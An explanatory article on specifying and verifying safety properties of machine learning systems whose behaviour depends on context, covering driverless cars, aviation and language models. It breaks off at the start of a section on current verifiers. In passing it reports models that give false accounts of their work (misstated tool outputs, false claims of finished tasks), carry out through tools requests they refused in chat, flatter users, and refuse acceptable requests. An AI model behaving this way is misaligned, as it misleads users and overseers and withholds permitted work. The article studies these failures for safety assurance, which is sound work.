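# Specifying and Verifying Safety Properties of Machine Learning Systems Whose Behaviour Varies by Context

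## What it means to show that a context-dependent system is safe

Safety verification means checking that a system stays within stated limits on the harm it may do. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, cars and medical devices. It is harder for machine learning systems because they learn their behaviour from examples, so inspectors have no written design to check it against. Their behaviour can also depend on circumstances that the tests left out. For example, a driverless car may handle dry streets but not flooded ones, and a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language.

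### Behaviour without a written design

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule, and a reviewer can compare it with the requirement. Programmers don't write such rules in deep learning, the method behind current language models and much of the perception in driverless cars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), data passes through layers of connected units, each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, and a reviewer could read them all without finding a rule, such as one about school buses, to compare with the requirement.

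Training data takes the place of the rule. Rueß and Burton (2022) wrote in *Safe AI*, a white paper on safety engineering, that the behaviour of a learned component "is specified using data". Each example pairs an input with the output the developers wanted. The trained component may not reproduce even those pairs, and nobody has stated what it should output for any other input. Established safety standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars, assume that engineers specify correct behaviour completely before operation, so Rueß and Burton concluded that the standards do not readily carry over to learned components.

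Testers can still run some of the old checks on a neural network, such as confirming that its arithmetic does not overflow. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the difficulty is characterising proper behaviour at the higher level, when the range of possible inputs is huge and the decision logic is largely unknown. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels count as a school bus. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already asked what a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system should do, would look like for a learned module.

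### How context changes behaviour

Context means everything that affects behaviour besides the immediate request or sensor reading, including weather, language, earlier conversation, instructions, tools and other agents. A trained model can be treated as a fixed function *f*(*x*, *c*) of a request or reading *x* and a context *c*. (Language models choose their words partly at random, so strictly the function gives probabilities of outputs.) The same *x* can give a safe output under one *c* and an unsafe output under another, so a tester who keeps *c* fixed learns only about that value of *c*.

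How much this matters in practice varies widely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). *AfriGuard* (2026) found that language models rarely refused unsafe prompts in most African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions, and refused the English translations more often. Some of that gap may come from the measurement method, because a second automated detector counted more refusals in the African languages than the first. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which human annotators made the final judgments, found a smaller gap. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with protection against jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat the safeguards) the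 weakest.

Behaviour can also vary with the conversation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which the phrasing of a user's message substantially changed the measured behaviour.

The starkest differences appear when models are given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) put 2,304 prompts to language models both as ordinary chat and with tools that could carry out the request. Models refused requests in text but still made the tool call, in some cases for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusal appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone instructed the model to act.

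Other agents are also part of the context. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a car that drives safely among human drivers but unsafely among other self-driving cars, which may behave differently from people.

Ordinary testing assumes that context has little effect on a system's behaviour. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that the system must behave the same way, or similarly enough, in testing and in use. A test is itself a context, so each case needs an argument that the behaviour will be similar enough.

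### Two claims

Two claims will serve as running examples.

- **The vehicle claim:** a driverless car stays stopped for a school bus whose red lights are flashing.
- **The assistant claim:** a language model misstates what its tools did in at most 1 of 10,000 responses. A tool here is a program the model can call, such as a web search or a calculator.

Both claims have been false of real products. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo issued the recall because its cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misstated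 tool outputs or invented results that no tool had produced. It found 65.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4, both above the 10 per 100,000 that the assistant claim allows.

Each claim expresses a **safety property**, a statement about what a system must never do (the vehicle claim) or may do only at a stated rate (the assistant claim). A **specification** is a safety property written precisely enough that a stated procedure can determine whether behaviour violates it. "Once the car has stopped for the bus, its speed remains zero until the red lights go off" is close to a specification because someone could check it against a recording.

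The **test oracle** is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output violates the specification. The car's own perception would make a poor oracle, because a car that failed to detect the lights would log no violation. For the assistant, Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader, and they note that the procedure they used to measure their rates may be imperfect. When the limit is as low as 1 in 10,000, even small grading errors matter. If an assistant never misstates anything but the grader wrongly flags 1 good response in 1,000, the measured failure rate is ten times the limit.

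**Verification** checks that a system meets its specification, and **validation** checks that the specification captures what people need. The *Singapore Consensus* phrases these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

The vehicle claim does badly on validation. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires a driver to stop before reaching the bus and wait until the bus moves, its driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal ends. A car that drives past without stopping breaks this law but satisfies the vehicle claim, which covers only cars that have stopped. A car also violates the claim if it moves off when the bus driver signals it to proceed, which the law allows. No amount of verification would reveal either problem.

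### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs a system received in training or testing and the mix it receives in use. If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct output, then *P*(*x*) is how often each input occurs, *P*(*y*) is how often each correct output occurs, and *P*(*y*|*x*) is how likely each output is to be the correct one for a given input. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out a common taxonomy that sorts shifts by which of these quantities change, with a residual class for shifts that fit none of the three forms below.

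In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, *P*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

A change of inputs can break the assistant claim even when every kind of input is familiar. The overall failure rate is an average over contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

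overall rate = Σ (share of context *c*) × (failure rate in context *c*)

Suppose an assistant misstates its tools in 1 of 100,000 simple responses and in 1 of 1,000 responses that involve long chains of tool calls. If 5% of responses involve long chains, the overall rate is about 6 per 100,000, and the claim holds. If that share rises to 20%, the rate is about 21 per 100,000, and the claim fails even though the model has not changed.

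**The frequency of outcomes changes.** In prior probability shift, also known as label shift, *P*(*y*) changes while *P*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Medical diagnosis is a natural example because, as *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) observes, the disease determines the symptoms. Suppose a diagnostic model correctly flags 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a trial where half the patients are sick, 90% of its alarms are right, but in a clinic where 1% are sick, only about 8% of its alarms are right. The symptoms and the model's two accuracy figures are the same in both places, but a doctor at the clinic who trusts an alarm as much as the trial suggested will usually be wrong.

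**In concept shift, the relation between input and correct output, *P*(*y*|*x*), changes.** In credit scoring, for example, after a sudden change in the economy, an applicant with the same income and history as last year's good borrowers may fail to repay. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest form of shift, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary concept shift. More test data from before the change does not help, because its answers are out of date.

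### The six parts of a safety claim

A complete safety claim specifies a system, a set of contexts, a property, the maximum rate at which the system violates that property in those contexts, a degree of confidence and the supporting evidence. Neither of the running claims includes all of these. Williams and colleagues made a complete claim when they registered in advance the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain frequency.

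| Part | Vehicle claim | Assistant claim | Claim by Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | a driverless car, release unnamed | a language model, unnamed | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Contexts | stops for a school bus with red lights flashing | unstated | a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic, March 2026 |
| Property | stays stopped | does not misstate what its tools did | no new type of misaligned behaviour |
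| Tolerated rate | zero | 1 in 10,000 responses | about 0.003% |
| Confidence | unstated | unstated | 95% |
| Evidence | unstated | unstated | audit of about 700,000 conversations |

The arithmetic in the last column is simple. At the threshold rate, a new type of misbehaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. The audit found none, but the 95% means little if the audit can miss misbehaviour that appears that often.

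Leaving a part out does more damage than it might seem.

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A system may also include filters that block what a model produces, so a claim about a model does not automatically apply to the system, or vice versa. Behaviour can also change between versions. For example, the rate of misstatements about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

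If a safety claim doesn't state which contexts it covers, readers will tend to assume it covers all of them. The traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and access through the API, so the result doesn't cover any of those. For vehicles, engineers call the stated set of conditions the operational design domain.

The property "the assistant is honest about its work" could mean many things. Williams and colleagues tracked different kinds of dishonesty separately in GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 responses, the model falsely claimed to be working in the background 8.3 times and falsely claimed to have finished a task 259.1 times.

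The *tolerated rate* of failure has to be a number with a unit, such as failures per response or per conversation, because "rarely" is too vague to base a release decision on. If failures are independent, one failure per 10,000 responses means a failure in about 1 in 500 conversations of twenty responses each.

How much confidence a test with no failures justifies depends on how many responses were checked. An assistant that makes a misstatement in 1 of every 1,000 responses, ten times the limit, would still make none in a sample of 100 about 90% of the time.

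*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether a test used multiple-choice or open-ended questions, so a safety score is hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones, if its assumptions hold. Statistical sampling bounds the failure rate, at a stated confidence level, for the mix of inputs sampled. A controlled experiment can show that changing one feature of the context changes the behaviour. Observing a deployed system reveals the failures people detected in real use, under the conditions and software of that period. A run-time check can catch or block a violation as it happens, if the check works. The vehicle claim allows no failures, so no finite number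 of successful stops could establish it. Developers usually have to combine several kinds of evidence in a structured argument called a safety case.

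## Turning a safety claim into a specification that can be checked

A safety claim starts as a concern that people could be hurt and has to end as a condition that a program or a reviewer can mark true or false. Engineers make this conversion in six steps. They name the hazard, write a requirement on the whole system, derive a requirement on the learned component, turn that component requirement into a checkable condition, choose the test oracle and set an acceptance threshold. Most mistakes happen in the choices made between steps, where a small change of wording can allow the behaviour that caused the concern.

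### From hazard to threshold

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. For the vehicle claim, the hazard is that a child gets off a school bus and crosses the road as a car drives through. For the assistant claim, the hazard is that a user acts on a result that no tool produced, such as a medicine dose that the assistant made up and attributed to a calculator.

The system requirement states what the whole product must do about the hazard. The car must stop before it reaches the bus and wait until the law lets it proceed. The assistant product must not give a user a false account of what its tools did. This requirement applies to the product rather than to the model alone, because a filter outside the model could help meet it by comparing each answer with the tool log and blocking the false ones.

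Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, recommends starting with a specification of the whole system. For an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles, an engineer can easily write that the distance to any obstacle must always exceed a minimum, whereas nobody knows how to define "a car" formally in terms of pixels. Starting from the system also shows which of the network's errors matter. Among the misclassified images that Seshia presents, one was irrelevant to braking and another was a real hazard, although both would count as errors if the network were assessed on its own.

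Next, engineers work out what the learned component must contribute. A car at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration *a* needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², *d* is about 36 metres. The perception component therefore has to report the flashing lights at least 36 metres before the stopping point and keep reporting them between flashes, when the lamps may be dark. For the assistant, every statement the model makes about a tool must match the log of that tool's calls and outputs.

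Splitting a requirement in this way is less reliable for learned components than for ordinary software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". In its earlier guidance, the *Concept Paper* on machine learning applications, EASA partly allows for this by asking developers to send any new requirement that emerges during training back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

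Under the checkable condition, an assistant's response is a violation if it reports a tool call that is missing from the log or an output that differs from the logged one. Someone still has to decide whether rounding 3.14159 to 3.1 counts as a difference, and whether leaving out a warning that the tool returned counts as a misstatement.

The oracle then applies the condition. For the car, the oracle could be a person who labels video from a camera on the bus and compares it with the car's speed log. For the assistant, a program can check whether a call took place and whether a quoted number matches, but a person or another model has to judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

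The last step is to set a threshold. The vehicle claim's limit is zero violations, which no amount of driving can prove, so a release decision needs a practical substitute, such as no violations in a stated number of staged encounters. The assistant claim's limit is 1 in 10,000 responses, but how strict that is depends on which responses count. If one response in ten uses a tool and violations occur only in those, the limit amounts to 1 in 1,000 tool-using responses. Counting only responses with a logged tool call would exclude every case in which the assistant says it searched the web but never did.

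### The vehicle claim as a formula

Linear temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. Each basic statement is true or false at each moment of a recording, and a formula is true or false of the recording as a whole. Let *r* mean "a school bus ahead has its red lights flashing" and *s* mean "the car is stationary". The vehicle claim becomes

G((*r* ∧ *s*) → (*s* W ¬*r*))

- G means "at every moment".
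- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- → means "if ... then".
- W is "weak until": the statement on its left stays true until the one on its right becomes true, or for ever if that never happens.

At every moment, if the lights are flashing and the car is stationary, the car stays stationary until the lights stop flashing. The ordinary "until" operator, U, would also require the lights to stop flashing eventually, which the car cannot control.

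A program can easily check a recording against this formula by dividing the recording into short time steps and looking for a step where the lights flash and the car is stationary, followed by a step where the lights still flash and the car moves. The recalled Waymo cars that stopped and then drove on would fail this check. To add the exceptions in Texas law, an engineer replaces ¬*r* with (¬*r* ∨ *m* ∨ *q*), where ∨ means "or", *m* means "the bus is moving" and *q* means "the bus driver signals the car to proceed".

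The formula shares the claim's gap: a car that never stops satisfies it, because *r* ∧ *s* is never true. Let *p* mean "the car is passing the bus". The formula G(*r* → ¬*p*) forbids passing while the lights flash, but it is too strict. If the lights come on when the car is 10 metres away at 15 metres per second, no driver could stop in time. An engineer can restrict the duty to cars that had room:

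G((*b* ∧ *e*) → (¬*p* W ¬*r*))

Here *b* means "the lights begin to flash at this moment" and *e* means "the car is farther from the bus than its stopping distance *d*". This version exempts a speeding car more often than a slow one, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. The specification therefore needs a second formula that limits speed near a stopped bus.

A bus hidden behind a lorry raises a similar difficulty. Since *r* describes the world and not the camera image, a car that passes the hidden bus violates the formula even though it couldn't see the lights. If *r* is redefined as "flashing and visible", that car satisfies the formula, but so does one that speeds past a lorry without being able to see around it. A better requirement would keep the stopping distance shorter than the distance the car can see. Choosing between these versions is a matter of validation,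 not logic, and should involve somebody who knows how children behave around buses.

Linear temporal logic also has no measure of elapsed time, so it can express "the car eventually stops" but not "the car stops within two seconds". Seshia recommends formalisms that combine true-or-false statements with quantities, including metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic. In signal temporal logic, the braking requirement G(dist > Δ), where Δ is the minimum distance, gives a margin as well as a verdict. The margin is the smallest value of dist − Δ in the recording. Runs with margins of 5 centimetres and 5 metres both pass, but a tester looking for failures would try small variations of the 5-centimetre run.

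### Writing down the operating conditions

The formula applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which developers make the safety claim. Engineers write an ODD as a list of parameters with a range for each, such as road type, speed, rainfall and light level. The list should also record dependencies between parameters. For example, the car may drive at 70 km/h on a dry road but only at 50 km/h in heavy rain.

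Aviation uses the term differently. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published them in November 2025. It had intended the *Concept Paper* of March 2024 as a basis for rules of this kind. In that paper, EASA separates two sets of conditions:

- The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system should work.
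- The ODD is the set of conditions under which the learned component (in EASA's words, the "AI/ML constituent") should work.

What carmakers call an ODD is roughly what EASA calls an OD (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). A reader comparing a car's safety documents with an aircraft's can easily confuse the two.

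The separation is useful because a component encounters conditions that the system's designers wouldn't think to list. Under EASA's scheme, the component's ODD refines the OD and may add parameters such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image, or blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's. If a driverless car may operate in fog but its camera network may not, another part of the system has to handle fog, perhaps radar or a rule that stops the car. In exceptional cases, the component's range can be wider, because training on a broader range may improve performance. Developers must trace each component parameter to the matching system parameter, where there is one, so that a reviewer can find gaps between the two ranges.

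How to do this well is unsettled. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) observes that engineers understand this allocation less well for learned components than for conventional aircraft systems. Werner and colleagues propose a table format and a sequence of steps, noting that regulators prescribe no method or tool. The scope of the guidance is also still growing. The 2024 paper covers only models that stop learning before approval and excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed successor that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

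EASA also classifies unusual data by how it relates to the ODD. An edge case has a rare value for one parameter, a corner case has rare values for at least two, and an outlier is outside the range of at least one. The most troublesome is a *novelty*, which is inside every listed range but would be outside the ODD if a missing parameter were added. Suppose a car's ODD lists rainfall but not standing water. An hour after a storm, a flooded road with zero rainfall would count as inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks the listed ranges would raise no alarm.

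### Covering the combinations

EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD, but a list of parameters is a poor guide to how much testing that takes. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked through an example. VerticalCAS is a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. The researchers described each situation with five variables and divided each variable into bins:

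| Variable | Bins |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 |
| Seconds to closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 |

One hundred well-chosen tests could cover every bin of every variable. But there are 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations of bins, so the tests would cover fewer than 1 in 500,000 of them. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only with a particular altitude, climb rate and time together.

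Stefani and colleagues define coverage as the share of combinations that contain at least one data point, and they require 100%. To make that feasible, they reduced the number of combinations to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advice. They then removed situations in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in the time left, or were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416. Existing simulation data with 1.97 million rows covered only 3.36% of the 192,000 combinations and 2.62% of the 76,416. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a dataset can have many rows and still cover few combinations.

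Some of the reductions are open to question. Dropping two variables made by far the largest cut, but one of them, the previous advice, is clearly context, because the same encounter may call for different advice depending on what the pilot has just heard. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky when testing the adviser, because the excluded combinations are the ones in which a mistaken instruction to climb could turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one.

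Even full coverage would only show that someone had tried each combination once. Stefani and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, since the model may have behaved incorrectly on a combination that someone tried.

The count is higher for language models. The method requires parameters that can be ordered, so it excludes purely categorical ones, which would include the language of a conversation or the set of available tools. If a developer instead lists 50 languages, 20 tools, 10 kinds of task and 10 conversation lengths, there are 100,000 combinations. Checking the assistant claim's failure rate separately in each would take roughly 30,000 failure-free responses per combination, or three billion in total.

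### Choosing a form of specification

Temporal logic suits properties of behaviour over time. Other properties need other kinds of specification, which differ in what a tester must produce to show a violation.

| Form | Example | What shows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output constraint | Refuse a loan to an applicant with no income | One input and its output |
| *k*-safety property | If a refused applicant's income falls, still refuse | Two or more runs, compared |
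| Temporal logic | Stay stationary until the lights stop | One recording |
| Probabilistic specification | Misstate tools in at most 1 of 10,000 responses | A large sample |
| Written behaviour rule | Be honest with the user | One response and a reader's judgement |

The simplest kind of specification is an input-output constraint. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines it as a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. A network satisfies the constraint if every input in *X* gives an output in *Y*. Most verification tools accept this form, often in a shared file format called VNN-LIB. A common example is local robustness, which requires a network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph. It gives no guarantee about images unlike that photograph, and a self-driving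 car's camera will record many of them.

Some expectations concern how outputs relate to each other. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) uses the loan example in the table. Refusing an applicant who earns 30,000 may be right, and so may approving one who earns 25,000, but doing both is wrong if the applicants are otherwise identical. A tester has to compare two runs to find this fault, so the requirement is a 2-safety property. Checking a *k*-safety property requires comparing *k* runs. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties.

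Effects of context are easy to state in this form. "If the model refuses a request in English, it refuses the same request in Amharic" is a 2-safety property, and so is "if the model refuses a request in chat, it also refuses to carry it out with a tool". To check either property, the tester holds the request *x* fixed, changes the context *c* and compares the outputs *f*(*x*, *c*).

Christakis and colleagues built a specification language, Nomos, for such properties. The user writes a condition on the inputs, some code that runs the model and a condition on the outputs. The software then generates related inputs and looks for violations. With this technique, called metamorphic testing, users don't need to know the correct output for each input, only how the outputs should relate. The researchers tested models for credit, reoffending risk, images, speech, hotel reviews and a simulated moon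 landing, and found violations in 33 of 52 combinations of property and model. The moon landing property compares ten games on the original terrain with ten easier games, so checking it takes 20 runs. Users choose the properties, so a violation shows that the model conflicts with the user's expectation, which may sometimes be wrong.

Hyperproperties are easy to specify incorrectly. For example, requiring that a tiny change to any image never changes its label is too strict. A chain of tiny changes connects any image to any other, so only a network that gives every image the same label would comply. Boetius and Leue discuss two repairs. One limits how much the network's scores may change, and the other lets the network flag inputs on which it isn't robust. They also warn about a fairness property that requires the same decision when only a sensitive attribute changes. Developers can satisfy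 it by hiding the attribute from the network, which doesn't ensure fairness in the real world.

A probabilistic specification limits how often something happens. The assistant claim can be written as

P(response misstates a tool) ≤ 0.0001

A specification that limits the failure rate has to state the mix of contexts, because the rate depends on it. No single response can violate such a limit, so the verdict has to come from a sample. That verdict could be wrong, and confidence intervals express this uncertainty. The specification also has to state whether the limit applies on average or within every context, because an assistant that often fails in a rare language can pass on average while serving that language's speakers badly.

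### Rules written in prose

Developers of language models also write their expectations in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when OpenAI, an application developer and a user disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explaining values and on the model's judgement, but it also sets a few absolute prohibitions. These documents cover far more behaviour than any formula could, but many of their rules are not specifications in the strict sense because a reader has to interpret them.

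Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires an assistant to be honest about its work, and another requires it to follow a developer's instruction not to discuss internal tools. If a user asks whether it searched the web, declining to answer satisfies both rules, while a false "no" breaks the first. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the rules allow "I can answer from what I know", which is true but misleading, and two models trained on the same text could also differ.

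*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested specifications by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between competing values and collecting responses from twelve leading models. The tests revealed principles that contradict each other, wording open to several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. Scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times the rate of specification violations, so disagreement is an easy way to find passages that need rewriting. Agreement is weaker evidence that a passage is clear, because models trained on similar data may misread it in the same way. Since the researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, the results don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

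*Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that when principles conflict or leave a case open, the outcome depends on the people who rank model outputs and on the training algorithm. The model then learns choices that are not in the written rules. The same review reports that the 2025 stress test found such failures even among models trained against one specification, along with systematic refusals of acceptable requests. A published rule is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned from it.

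### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every specification depends on its oracle, and rarer failures require a better one. Human judgment is the usual standard, but reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 responses and each flags 10 as misstating a tool, with only 4 flagged by both. Their verdicts match on 99.988% of the responses, yet the failure count is 4 if both must agree, 10 if either reviewer works alone, and 16 if one flag is enough. The assistant claim allows 10, so the assistant passes with the first two counts and fails with the third. The specification therefore has to fix the rule for combining votes before anyone sees the results.

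Human review of every response is too slow for rates this low, so developers use models as graders. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *h* the share of failures that the grader catches and *w* the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged rate = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Suppose the grader from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1 good response in 1,000, catches 90% of failures. Per 100,000 responses, a perfect assistant would get 100 flags and an assistant exactly at the limit would get 109. If the tester's estimate of *w* is off by 10%, the error is 10 flags, which is more than the difference of 9 between the two assistants.

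In principle the tester can correct for this by solving the equation:

*p* = (flagged rate − *w*)/(*h* − *w*)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *w*. People would have to check about 400,000 good responses by hand to estimate *w* with a standard error of half the limit.

Having people review only the flagged responses takes much less work. In a million responses from the assistant at the limit, the grader flags about 1,090, of which 90 are real failures. A team can read all 1,090 in a few days. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add about 10 false failures to the 90 real ones, which is tolerable.

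Reviewing flagged responses doesn't find the failures that the grader misses. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 responses and the grader catches only half of all failures, an assistant that fails twice in 10,000 will appear to meet the limit. With a grader known to catch at least half, the tester must therefore show that the confirmed rate is below 1 in 20,000. The share of failures a grader catches is hard to measure. Developers can plant false statements about tools in real responses and count how many the grader catches, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The alternative is to read a random sample of unflagged responses, but if 1 in 10,000 contains a missed failure, testers will have to read about 10,000 to find each one.

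A grader's error rates can also vary by context, as the disagreement between detectors in *AfriGuard* suggests. A grader tested on short English chats may miss more failures in Amharic, or in a log of fifty tool calls, so a low failure count there could mean only that the grader missed failures. Testers need to measure *h* and *w* separately in each context the claim covers.

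## Mathematical proofs about a neural network

When a specification constrains numbers that a network itself produces, a program can check them directly, without a grader. A neural network verifier tries to establish whether a network satisfies an input-output constraint for every input in a stated region. Even a small region contains too many inputs to run one at a time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

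Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which compute ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). A positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The specification is that *y* must be at most 1.5 for every *x* between −1 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range through the network instead of a single number. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) are each between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum, *y*, between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this doesn't prove the property. It doesn't show a violation either, because no *x* gives *y* = 2. One unit reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the other only at *x* = −1, but the intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same *x*.

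Splitting the region at *x* = 0 recovers the lost information. When *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is exactly 0 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the two terms swap roles and *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose, divides the problem and bounds each part. It can divide the range of an input, as above, or split the problem by whether a particular unit receives a positive or a negative number. Within each case, that unit is linear. Once every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear and the verifier can find its exact maximum. Most tools also search for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the constraint.

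Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the lines gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

The *x* terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, are functions of *x*. Linear bound propagation applies this idea layer by layer through a large network.

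All these methods are *sound* when correctly programmed, meaning they never report a property as proved when it is false in the model being checked. A *complete* method also eventually proves or disproves every property it is given. Interval bounds alone are incomplete because they can return "unknown". Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, but it may take a very long time. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of positive and negative cases, so the method is practical only when good bounds rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

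### Aircraft collision avoidance

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used it in *Reluplex* (2017) to demonstrate an early verifier. Each of the system's neural networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property requires that the advice never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

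The designers handled part of the context by training 45 separate networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A proof about one network therefore covers one previous piece of advice and one time value. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 verification problems.

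These problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They found a proof in 139 cases and a counterexample in 47. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide, since that depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond, which closed-loop verification examines.

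### How hard the problem is in general

The ACAS Xu networks have become easy to verify, but no known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

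The SAT ReLU benchmark shows why verification is difficult. It converts logic puzzles with true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are even harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Deciding whether two such transformers always behave alike is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed can grow exponentially with their size. The paper also cites a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the kind language models use, if the precision of the numbers has no fixed limit.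 This means no algorithm can always give the right answer.

These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out verifying a particular transformer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, acknowledges that they are worst-case results but argues that they make general guarantees of alignment unlikely. A deployed language model also uses fixed-precision numbers and has a maximum input length, so in principle someone could check every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens, which is too many to check in practice.

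### What verifiers can do now

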